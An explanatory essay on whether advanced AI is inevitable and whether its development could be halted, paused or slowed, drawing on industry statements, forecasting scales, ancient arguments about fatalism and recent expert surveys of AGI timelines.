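# Is advanced AI inevitable, and could its development be halted?

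## What do people mean when they say that advanced AI is inevitable?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. In late 2026 this means large models that write prose and software, solve mathematical problems and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through a network and repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model to answer queries or do tasks is called inference. Training and inference both require computing power, or "compute", which researchers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in specialised chips.

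Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Others use the term AGI differently. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, traces it to 1997, when it was used to draw a contrast with the rule-based "expert systems" of the time. The institute also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Whether AGI is inevitable depends on which definition is used. "Advanced AI" below covers AGI and anything beyond it.

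AI is progressing quickly. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs Anthropic, one of those companies, so he has a stake in the matter. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* added in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models now do more of the work of building the next ones, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Few companies develop the most advanced models. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, dominate the frontier; Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. China is the rival country that most worries American developers, though Alberto considers it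 well behind.

### Four claims in one word

In a Guardian essay arguing that AGI is not inevitable, the journalist Garrison Lovely begins with some well-known statements of the opposite view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. The manifesto of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, describes "technocapital" as the engine of progress and asserts that "this engine cannot be stopped". Lovely reports that people inside the AI companies reason that "if we don't, someone else will do it – less responsibly, of course".

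Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it some day, that somebody will build it soon, that somebody will build it whatever anyone does, or that its effects on society are already fixed. Most of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, someone might expect AGI within three years because she thinks governments will not act to stop it, yet be quite sure that they could. Strictly speaking, an outcome is inevitable only if no choice open to the relevant agents would prevent it, so the word means little until the speaker names the agents and a date.

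Some people mean only that advanced AI will be built some day. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote in January 2026 that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably since the control of fire. His reason is that the method is simple, because the capability more or less emerges from enough data and raw computation in the right combination. That is a decent reason to expect many groups to discover the method sooner or later, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could keep them from getting what they need to use it. A few lines later, Amodei proposes slowing autocracies down for some years by denying them chips and the equipment to make them. Because the claim has no date, it is also compatible with a delay of a century, which most people who want a halt would consider a great success.

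Calling advanced AI inevitable can also mean that it will arrive soon. In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei says that AI "more capable than everyone" may be only one to two years away. The AI Now Institute regards such announcements as part of the industry's sales pitch to investors. As counterevidence, it cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, well before the acceleration that Amodei describes, so it is weak evidence about the situation now. It also covered only one route to AGI, and a respondent could have rejected that route and still thought AGI certain within the century.

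Some people mean that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, makes this claim with the fewest qualifications. Its essay *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Even this version leaves open how long the delay could be, which matters to someone deciding whether to support a ban that might hold for two years or for eighty.

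The e/acc version is meant to rest on physics. In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes the manifesto's line that "going back is not an option" and reports its appeal to the second law of thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by founders of the movement, gives a fuller derivation. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", which holds that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy and turn more of it into entropy. They describe life as one such form, intelligence as a faster one, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence made of many people and firms. They conclude that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe".

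Even if all of that is right, we could not infer from a statistical bias among possible futures when advanced AI will arrive, or which civilisation on which planet will build it. The notes do not treat the outcome as settled either. They aim to help the process accelerate and complain that over-regulation slows it down, which it could hardly do if human choices made no difference to the pace. The appeal to following the universe's will also fails, because nothing about what anyone ought to do follows from what physics favours. A reader who commented under the notes illustrated the problem by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because nature favours the recycling of her nitrogen.

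The reply that Lovely heard about inside the companies, that a less careful rival would build advanced AI anyway, is more modest and much harder to dismiss. Amodei argues that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. These claims concern what one company, or the democracies together, could prevent. They don't cover an agreement to stop among all the states able to build advanced AI. Amodei doubts such an agreement for a different reason. He cannot see how anyone would convince the authoritarian states, because the technology is so valuable, economically and militarily, and the means of enforcement are so poor. His judgement about what governments would accept and what others could enforce may be correct, but it doesn't show that their choices would make no difference.

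Treating what one company can't prevent as something nobody can prevent has practical consequences. The AI Now Institute complains that the claim that another company will get there first lends AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing, although a government could restrain both companies. Altman's position in September 2026 was less fatalistic than that claim. Citing Bloomberg News, Nick Devor wrote in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. In worrying about this, Altman assumed that coordination would work.

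**Fixed effects.** The last claim is that once advanced AI exists, its effects on society are also inevitable. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, reads the company as claiming that technology determines how societies turn out, and that the world after extensive automation will by default be very good. The reply's author, who admits to being more of a technological determinist than most, says Mechanize argues at length for the first point but spends only about a paragraph and a half on the second. *Human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable but denies that its outcomes converge, so it accepts the "some day" claim but not this one.

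In January, Amodei likewise wrote of "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), calling the test inevitable but leaving its result open. He is more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its developers and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

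Many critics of inevitability talk are disputing this last claim. Dave Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes markets by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University, argued that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what people build and who benefits. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* asks journalists to resist corporate narratives of inevitability about AI's effects on work. All three could be right, and somebody might still build superintelligence in 2029. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* responds more directly to Mechanize's argument. He maintains that people can influence which technologies come first by pushing some forward ahead of others, which contradicts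 the claim that the order is fixed.

### Halt, pause and slowdown

Proposals to restrain AI differ as much as the claims about its inevitability. A halt stops the training of models more capable than existing ones, but people can keep using existing models unless a proposal says otherwise. A pause is a halt meant to end after a set time or when set conditions are met. A slowdown, which Amodei calls pacing, reduces the rate of capability progress without stopping it, for instance by requiring companies to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

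The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*). Musk signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* contrasts the letter with Amodei's proposal of September 2026, in which he specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

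An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. That bans "only delay" a technology is a serious objection to a permanent halt, but it doesn't count against a pause, which is meant to delay. An objection to a pause has to be that the delay would be too short or that nobody would use it well. Amodei held the second view in 2023, when he thought the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them.

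### Three senses of "feasible"

People who say that a halt is not feasible may mean that nobody would have the technical means to enforce it, because outsiders could not detect a forbidden training run or could not stop one. They may mean that it is politically infeasible, because the governments that matter will not adopt it. Or they may mean that it would not last, because a party would cheat or withdraw, or because algorithmic progress (improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute) would enable more and more groups to carry out dangerous training.

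People tend to mix the three meanings in public arguments. When Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in January, he mentioned the lack of an enforcement mechanism and the difficulty of convincing authoritarian states in the same sentence. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert on political attainability, who thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Alberto was also talking about political attainability in September, when he concluded that a slowdown "ain't happening" after President Donald Trump had refused one and China's Global Times had denounced Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Mechanize's remark about delay is about how long a ban could last.

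The distinction matters because the three kinds of obstacle change at different speeds. Engineers need time to develop a method for detecting training runs, but a government can reverse its position in a week, so a judgement about what is politically possible can quickly go out of date. In January, Amodei saw room only for "a slight moderation", but by September he was calling for companies and governments to slow AI development across the whole frontier.

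### The main camps

Some people think a halt is impossible. Mechanize and the e/acc manifesto, for example, argue that any ban would fail or at most delay advanced AI. Others think governments could stop frontier AI but would be unwise to, because they would give up its benefits or let a rival take the lead. Trump's reported comment that "whoever wins AI wins" fits this view, since it implies that a country can choose whether to race. A third group wants a slowdown, in which capabilities keep growing but slowly enough to leave time for safety work. Amodei belongs to this group, even though he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all spoken in favour of his proposal. A fourth group wants an international halt, with states jointly forbidding developers to train more capable models until they know how to make them safe.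 In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) takes a position close to this one. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

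## What separates a very likely outcome from an inevitable one?

Someone who thinks AGI is very likely to arrive by 2040 could belong to any of these camps. "Very likely" describes a forecaster's confidence that something will happen, whereas the camps mostly disagree about what would happen if governments or companies acted differently.

### What "very likely" means in numbers

People interpret "very likely" so differently that some organisations have defined it numerically. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. On this scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 percent, and "virtually certain" means 99 percent or more. American intelligence analysts follow the Office of the Director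 of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, which sets "very likely" at 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" at 95 to 99. The ICD 203 scale stops at 99 percent, so it has no term for an inevitable outcome.

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent explained in *Words of Estimative Probability* why he had wanted a table that assigned odds to words like "probable". In March 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A senior State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind and was startled to hear 65 percent, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The table he and a colleague drew up put "almost certain" at about 93 percent, give or take six points, and "probable" at about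 75, give or take twelve. They listed certainty in a separate row, at 100 percent. Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other such words.

Depending on the scale, a very likely outcome may have up to a one in five chance of not happening. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend stating both chances, because people react worse to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving. Someone following this advice who gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving by some date would also state the 10 percent chance that it won't arrive by then.

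Kent also noticed that some estimates concern things nobody can know yet. He imagined an officer describing aerial photographs of a foreign airfield. The officer infers from the parked aircraft that the airfield is almost certainly military, and somebody in that country knows whether he is right. He adds that the country will probably lengthen the runway, but its leaders may not have decided yet. Forecasts of AGI involve both undiscovered facts, such as how much compute AGI would take, and decisions nobody has made, such as whether governments will let companies use that much. Kent's readers wanted to know what a foreign power would do, whereas a government reading a forecast about AI is partly reading a prediction of its own behaviour, which it is free to change.

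### How a high probability can depend on a choice

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the major governments will adopt serious restraints on frontier AI. If they do, she gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, since someone might evade the restraints. If they don't, she gives it 97.8 percent. These are conditional probabilities: each is the probability of AGI given that something else happens. To get her overall figure, Anna weights each one by the chance of its condition:

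0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.978 ≈ 0.02 + 0.88 = 0.90

Ben also gives AGI a 90 percent chance, but he thinks that restraints would make no difference, so his figure is the same with or without them. His remaining 10 percent is the chance that AGI is too hard to build by that date. Anna and Ben would give the same answer in a survey, and both could call AGI "very likely" on either official scale. But if some event raised the chance of restraint from 10 to 50 percent, Anna's forecast would fall to 59 percent and Ben's would stay at 90.

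If a forecaster gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving, she gives effective restraint at most a 10 percent chance. We can't infer from that forecast alone how well restraint would work if governments adopted it. Even a 99 percent forecast is compatible with a ban that would always succeed, provided the forecaster thinks governments have at most a 1 percent chance of adopting one. Such a low chance of adoption is a serious political obstacle, and a campaigner might reasonably decide to work on something else, but it doesn't show that bans don't work.

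Anna also has to be careful about where her 20 percent comes from. A government considering a ban needs to know the chance of AGI if it imposed one now, with everything else as it is. That may be quite different from the chance of AGI in futures where governments happen to have imposed a ban. If governments would agree to a ban only after AI progress had stalled, when they would lose little by giving it up, AGI would rarely arrive in futures with a ban, but mainly because of the stall. If they would act only when AGI was a few months away, bans would look less effective than an early ban would be.

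Both official guides call for this separation. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to assess a conditional finding separately from the condition it depends on, since they may be sure of the link but very unsure of the condition. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires analysts to state any assumption that is "the linchpin of an argument" and to explain what follows if it is wrong. A forecaster who publishes a date for AGI without saying that it assumes no government will intervene leaves out the information a government would most need.

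### The lazy argument

People have argued since antiquity that there is no point in trying to prevent something that will happen. Cicero discusses this argument in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum hosts in Latin and English. In his example, you are fated either to recover from an illness or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the lazy or idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

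Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need fate. It is no stronger or weaker if it starts from "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover", and Uzquiano's *Fatalism* sets out a modern version that begins "Either it is now true that you will recover". Garrett's *Fatalism* takes up a variant, described by the philosopher Michael Dummett, that was popular in London during the wartime bombing. It says that either a bomb will kill you or it won't, so precautions are either useless or unnecessary. The same argument applied to AI would be that either somebody will build AGI or nobody will. If somebody will, they will do it whether or not governments try to stop them, and if nobody will, governments don't need to try.

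Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but argued that some events are fated only together with others. Socrates may be fated to die on a certain day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, we can't add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because fathering the child is part of what is fated. Nor can Milo be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, calling a doctor may be as much a part of your fate as recovering, and you may recover because you called.

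The mistake is in the words "whether or not". If it is true that you will recover, you will recover given what you will actually do. It doesn't follow that you would have recovered if you had done something else.

This reply succeeds against the AI version of the argument. If somebody does build AGI in 2035, it will be because firms made the chips, utilities supplied the electricity and governments allowed both. Even if it is already true that this will happen, it doesn't follow that it would have happened if governments had refused. Mechanize's essay, however, claims that AGI will come regardless of what we choose, like the death of Socrates in Chrysippus's example. It doesn't infer this from truths about the future, so the reply doesn't refute it. The claim might be true, but to find out we would need to look at how technologies have developed, because an argument about the word "will"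 can't settle it.

Chrysippus's examples also differ in whether they depend on a specific person. Oedipus couldn't have been born without Laius, but Milo could presumably have wrestled any of a dozen opponents. He would still have wrestled if one of them had stayed at home, but not if all of them had. An engineer at an AI company is usually in the position of one of those wrestlers, because others could build AGI if she quit, but no one could if all the engineers did.

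Some critics think Chrysippus avoided the real difficulty. According to Cicero, Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that if prior causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power, including whether we call the doctor. In an essay on the Stoics, Shanshashvili quotes a similar objection from the scholar Keith Seddon, that if you were also fated to call the doctor, the fatalist's position is unaffected. A determinist about AI could likewise say that prior causes have already determined that governments won't act.

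Perhaps they have, but the same would be true of investors' decisions to pay for data centres, and no investor concludes that the data centres will be built whether or not she pays. Determinism applies equally to those who build AI and those who want to stop it, so it can't show that only the second group is wasting its time. Determinism also differs from fatalism. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) distinguishes them by noting that fatalism makes no reference to causes, and adds that some determinists believe in free will while all fatalists deny it.

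### Inevitable for whom?

The difference depends on how much would have to change for the outcome to be different. In *Nature and history*, Bouterse (2016) defines inevitability for historians of science by asking whether the paths that history could have taken converge on roughly the same result or lead to different ones. The First World War was inevitable in this sense if it would also have broken out in histories where Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived in 1914. If the war depended on his death, it wasn't inevitable, even if the laws of physics fixed the path of the bullet.

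The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats historical necessity as a matter of degree. Bakaiev, in a thesis at Central European University, reports the definition from her chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009): the less sensitive an event is to initial conditions, the more necessary and less contingent it is. Western civilisation was necessary in this sense if it would have emerged even after a Persian victory at Salamis. Bakaiev doubts that any historical event is completely insensitive to initial conditions. He argues that an event is hard to prevent, but still not inevitable, when several causes would each have been enough to produce it. The race between several companies to build AGI is a good example.

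Bakaiev also notes that events look more inevitable when they are described more vaguely. Nationalism, imperialism and the conflict in the Balkans made a European war likely early in the twentieth century, but they gave no particular reason to expect it on 28 July 1914. Similarly, "somebody will build AGI some day" is a much safer prediction than "an American company will build AGI by 2030". People often defend the vague prediction and then base their plans on the precise one.

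Whether an outcome seems inevitable also depends heavily on which alternatives we consider. Bouterse thinks much of the disagreement between historians is about what counts as historically possible. If we assume at the outset that the United States and China will never agree to anything, nearly every remaining path leads to AGI, but we have assumed the most important part of the conclusion. A critic can make the opposite mistake by including a treaty that no government would sign.

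For practical purposes, an outcome is inevitable for an agent to the extent that its probability stays the same whatever that agent does. Anna's 90 percent would hardly change if one engineer left a frontier company, because the company would hire another. If the whole company stopped, its rivals might get there some months later, and the figure might fall by a point or two. If all the major governments adopted restraints, it would fall to 20 percent. AGI by that date is therefore practically inevitable for the engineer but far from inevitable for the governments acting together. How far a single government could change the figure depends partly on how its rivals would respond, and its expectations about them may affect what it does.

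We should also count everything that an agent could do. Besides resigning, the engineer could testify to a legislature or persuade two hundred colleagues to leave with her, which might have more effect than her absence alone. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, Ben-Menahem argues that we can't understand what it means for an individual to make a difference without considering what would have happened otherwise. Even if the outcome would have been almost exactly the same, whether the engineer may take the job is a separate question.

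### When a likely outcome can be treated as given

People routinely treat very likely outcomes as certain, and they are often right to. Suppose an education ministry thinks AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving within its planning period and can't affect that chance. A course that prepares pupils for AGI costs $10 million and brings benefits of $100 million if AGI arrives. The expected value of the course is 0.9 × 100 − 10, or $80 million. If the ministry rounded 90 percent up to 100, it would calculate $90 million instead, but it would fund the course either way.

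Suppose that closing a country's teacher-training colleges would save $10 million if AGI arrives and makes them redundant, but would cost $200 million if AGI doesn't arrive and the country has to rebuild them. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving, the expected value of closing them is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, which is a loss of $11 million. A ministry that treated AGI as certain would instead expect to save $10 million.

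If an outcome has probability *p*, acting as though it were certain is worthwhile only when the loss from being wrong is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain from being right. That limit is nine times the gain at 90 percent and ninety-nine times at 99 percent. For the colleges, the loss is twenty times the gain, so a 90 percent chance isn't high enough but a 99 percent chance would be. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly point out that an improbable climate outcome can matter a great deal for a decision when its effects are large, long-lasting or irreversible.

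People who can influence the outcome have another reason not to treat a very likely outcome as certain. Suppose a diplomatic effort costs $1 billion and raises the chance of restraint from 10 to 11 percent. On Anna's figures, it lowers the chance of AGI by the given date by about 0.78 percentage points. If AGI's arrival by then would do a trillion dollars of harm on balance, the effort is worth about $7.8 billion, nearly eight times its cost. If AGI would instead bring a trillion dollars of net benefit, the effort does $7.8 billion of damage, and people who want AGI should spend money opposing it. Anyone who treats AGI as certain will conclude that the effort has no effect, which is correct on Ben's figures but badly wrong on Anna's.

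You can reasonably take a very likely outcome as given when you can't noticeably affect it and the harm from being wrong wouldn't be much greater than the benefit of being right. An engineer choosing which programming tools to learn can assume that AI will keep improving, but a legislature deciding whether to regulate AI can't, because the forecast depends partly on its decision.

### Sooner or later

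Ben might accept all of this and reply that restraint has to succeed every year, because a single failure is enough to produce AGI. If there is a 2 percent chance of somebody building AGI in each year that nobody has yet built it, the chance of getting through a century without it is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. AGI therefore has about an 87 percent chance of arriving within the century, and its arrival becomes certain if we wait for ever.

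The calculation is right, but it depends on the yearly chance staying at 2 percent. If the chance starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, to 1.8 percent and then 1.62, the chance that AGI is ever developed is only about 18 percent, roughly what a constant 2 percent gives in ten years. If the yearly chance rises by a tenth each year instead, AGI is more likely than not within two decades.

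| Chance of AGI each year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 18% | 33% | 87% | 100% |
| 2% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 12% | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| 2% at first, rising by a tenth each year | 28% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

An event is certain to happen eventually if the sum of its yearly chances over all future years grows without limit. It may never happen if that sum is finite and no single year's chance is 100 percent, as in the falling case, where the yearly chances add up to only 20 percentage points.

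An event that is certain to happen eventually may still come too late to matter to us. If the chance of AGI arriving in each year were 2 percent divided by the number of the year (2 percent, 1 percent, 0.67 percent and so on), AGI would be certain in the long run, but it would take about 600 trillion years to become more likely than not.

Which of these patterns best describes AI is an empirical question. Algorithmic progress and cheaper chips raise the yearly chance of AGI by enabling more groups to build it. The chance might fall if inspectors got better at their work, or if countries built their economies around existing models and lost interest in replacing them. People who say AGI will come "sooner or later" usually assume that the chance won't fall towards zero, and they need a reason for thinking so.

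The same argument applies to restraint. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that governments will agree on a permanent and effective ban, they will eventually agree on one. If AGI also has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, it has only an even chance of ever arriving, because whichever comes first prevents the other.

### How believing in inevitability can make it come true

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay to describe a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the failure as proof that they were right.

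The belief that AGI is inevitable could work in a similar way. Conee, in *Fatalism*, observes that we hope and worry about things we consider open, but try to resign ourselves to bad things we consider fated. If officials resign themselves to AGI, they won't fund research into how to monitor a ban, and when someone proposes a ban, they will correctly reply that nobody knows how to monitor it. Suppose forecasters spread the view that AGI is coming regardless, and this reduces the chance of restraint in Anna's example from 10 to 2 percent. The chance of AGI then rises from 90 to 96 percent, and the next forecaster will correctly report 96 percent.

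A confident forecast can also have the opposite effect. If it frightens governments enough to raise the chance of restraint to 40 percent, Anna's figure falls to about 67 percent. There are examples of both effects. Altman reportedly worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. That belief can prevent coordination even when it is false, because a company that expects its rivals to carry on has more reason to carry on itself. But Amodei became much more willing to slow down in 2026, after concluding that progress was accelerating. These anecdotes don't show which effect is larger.

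If talk of inevitability makes AGI more likely, then AGI depends on people's choices, which counts against the view that it is strictly inevitable. Beliefs can only affect outcomes that depend on what people do. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, for example, doesn't make the eclipse any more likely.

None of this gives forecasters a reason to publish lower numbers than they believe. If AGI has a 90 percent chance of arriving, schools and hospitals need to know. But a forecaster who publishes only "90 percent" encourages people to give up. She can avoid that without losing accuracy by also publishing how likely AGI is if its development is restrained and how likely it is if not.

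### Outcomes that are not inevitable but that nobody can stop

Having shown that AGI isn't inevitable, critics of inevitability sometimes wrongly conclude that somebody is in a position to stop it. The word "contingent", which scholars use for things that could have gone otherwise, encourages this mistake. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects some examples in which the word refers to chance and unpredictability and others in which it refers to people's freedom to act. An outcome may be contingent in one of these senses but not the other.

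An outcome can be uncertain even if no one can control it. Ben, for example, doesn't regard AGI as inevitable, because he thinks it has a 10 percent chance of not arriving by the date in question. But all of that 10 percent is the chance that the technical problem proves too hard, which no law or campaign would increase.

An outcome can also depend entirely on human choices without depending on any particular person's choice. A traffic jam wouldn't happen if enough drivers stayed at home, but no driver can prevent it by staying at home herself, and there may be nobody who can persuade the rest. "Humanity could stop building AI" is true in the same sense as "the drivers could have stayed at home." For AI development to stop, someone in particular would have to act early enough, with the means to do so and enough influence to bring in the others whose cooperation is necessary. Anna's 10 percent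 chance of restraint is her estimate of how likely it is that such people exist and will act in time. Her 20 percent chance of AGI under restraint is a separate estimate of how well their efforts would work.

Neither estimate follows from the claim that AGI isn't inevitable, which Ben already accepts. To persuade him to support a halt, someone would have to show him that a halt would make AGI less likely.

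## What do forecasts of AI progress assume about human choices?

Anna's and Ben's 90 percent is a made-up figure, and many real forecasters are less sure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in a round held in April and May, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. That only just counts as "very likely" on the American intelligence scale and is below the climate panel's threshold for the same term.

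The institute defines AGI strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median answers were 80 percent and 2047.

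Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest round, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio covers the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The combined forecast is an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date was 2047 in the 2023 round and 2059 in 2022. AI Impacts published the new figures in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect anything that has happened since.

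### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from forecasters predicting different things. AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. They are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio the researchers aren't sure why.

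At the other extreme, some researchers think AGI is already here. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3 percent said such a system exists and another 24.3 percent expected one within two years.

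Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses another definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises it as too hard to meet because it includes robotics, and too easy because it leaves out the ability to work on long projects or have new scientific ideas. A model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A group of 33 superforecasters used the same definition in 2022 and gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2048, a much later forecast than that of Metaculus's users. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and many people have since moved their estimates earlier.

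| Forecast | Respondents | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Expert panel | Better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | Every task, better and cheaper | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same survey | Every occupation automatable | 50% by 2098 |
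| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Level of a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | 47% say it exists or is at most two years away |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 33 people | Metaculus's definition | 25% by 2048 |

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own subject. AI Impacts' survey may be biased the other way, because staff at frontier companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. Only about 10 percent of the people invited to take that survey replied.

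Even people answering the same question disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts from the panel's first rounds to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than those of AI company leaders.

### What respondents are told to assume

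A date for AGI also depends on what the forecaster assumes governments and companies will do. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) makes all its estimates of when machines will outperform people conditional on "human scientific activity" continuing "without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the next survey, shortens the condition to "If science continues undisrupted".

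The condition leaves unclear whether a halt would count as a disruption. One respondent may think a worldwide ban on training larger models plainly disrupts science, and leave it out of her forecast. Another may reason that biology and physics would carry on as before, so his forecast has to allow for a ban. A third might support a halt and not regard it as "negative". Their answers are all averaged together, and nobody can tell afterwards how much the average allows for government action. If the 2024 round kept the condition, its forecast of 2042 is ambiguous in the same way.

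Some forecasts explicitly assume no restraint. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even if accurate, this estimate can't be a reason for fatalism, because governments and companies could regulate or slow development. Williams presumably included the condition because he thinks it matters.

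Survey designers can also build an assumption about human choices into a question with a single word. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted AI Impacts' question about the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. The organisers specified in parentheses that AI progress was "unimpeded". The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The gap may be partly due to the added word, but also to the two years of AI progress between the surveys and to an audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

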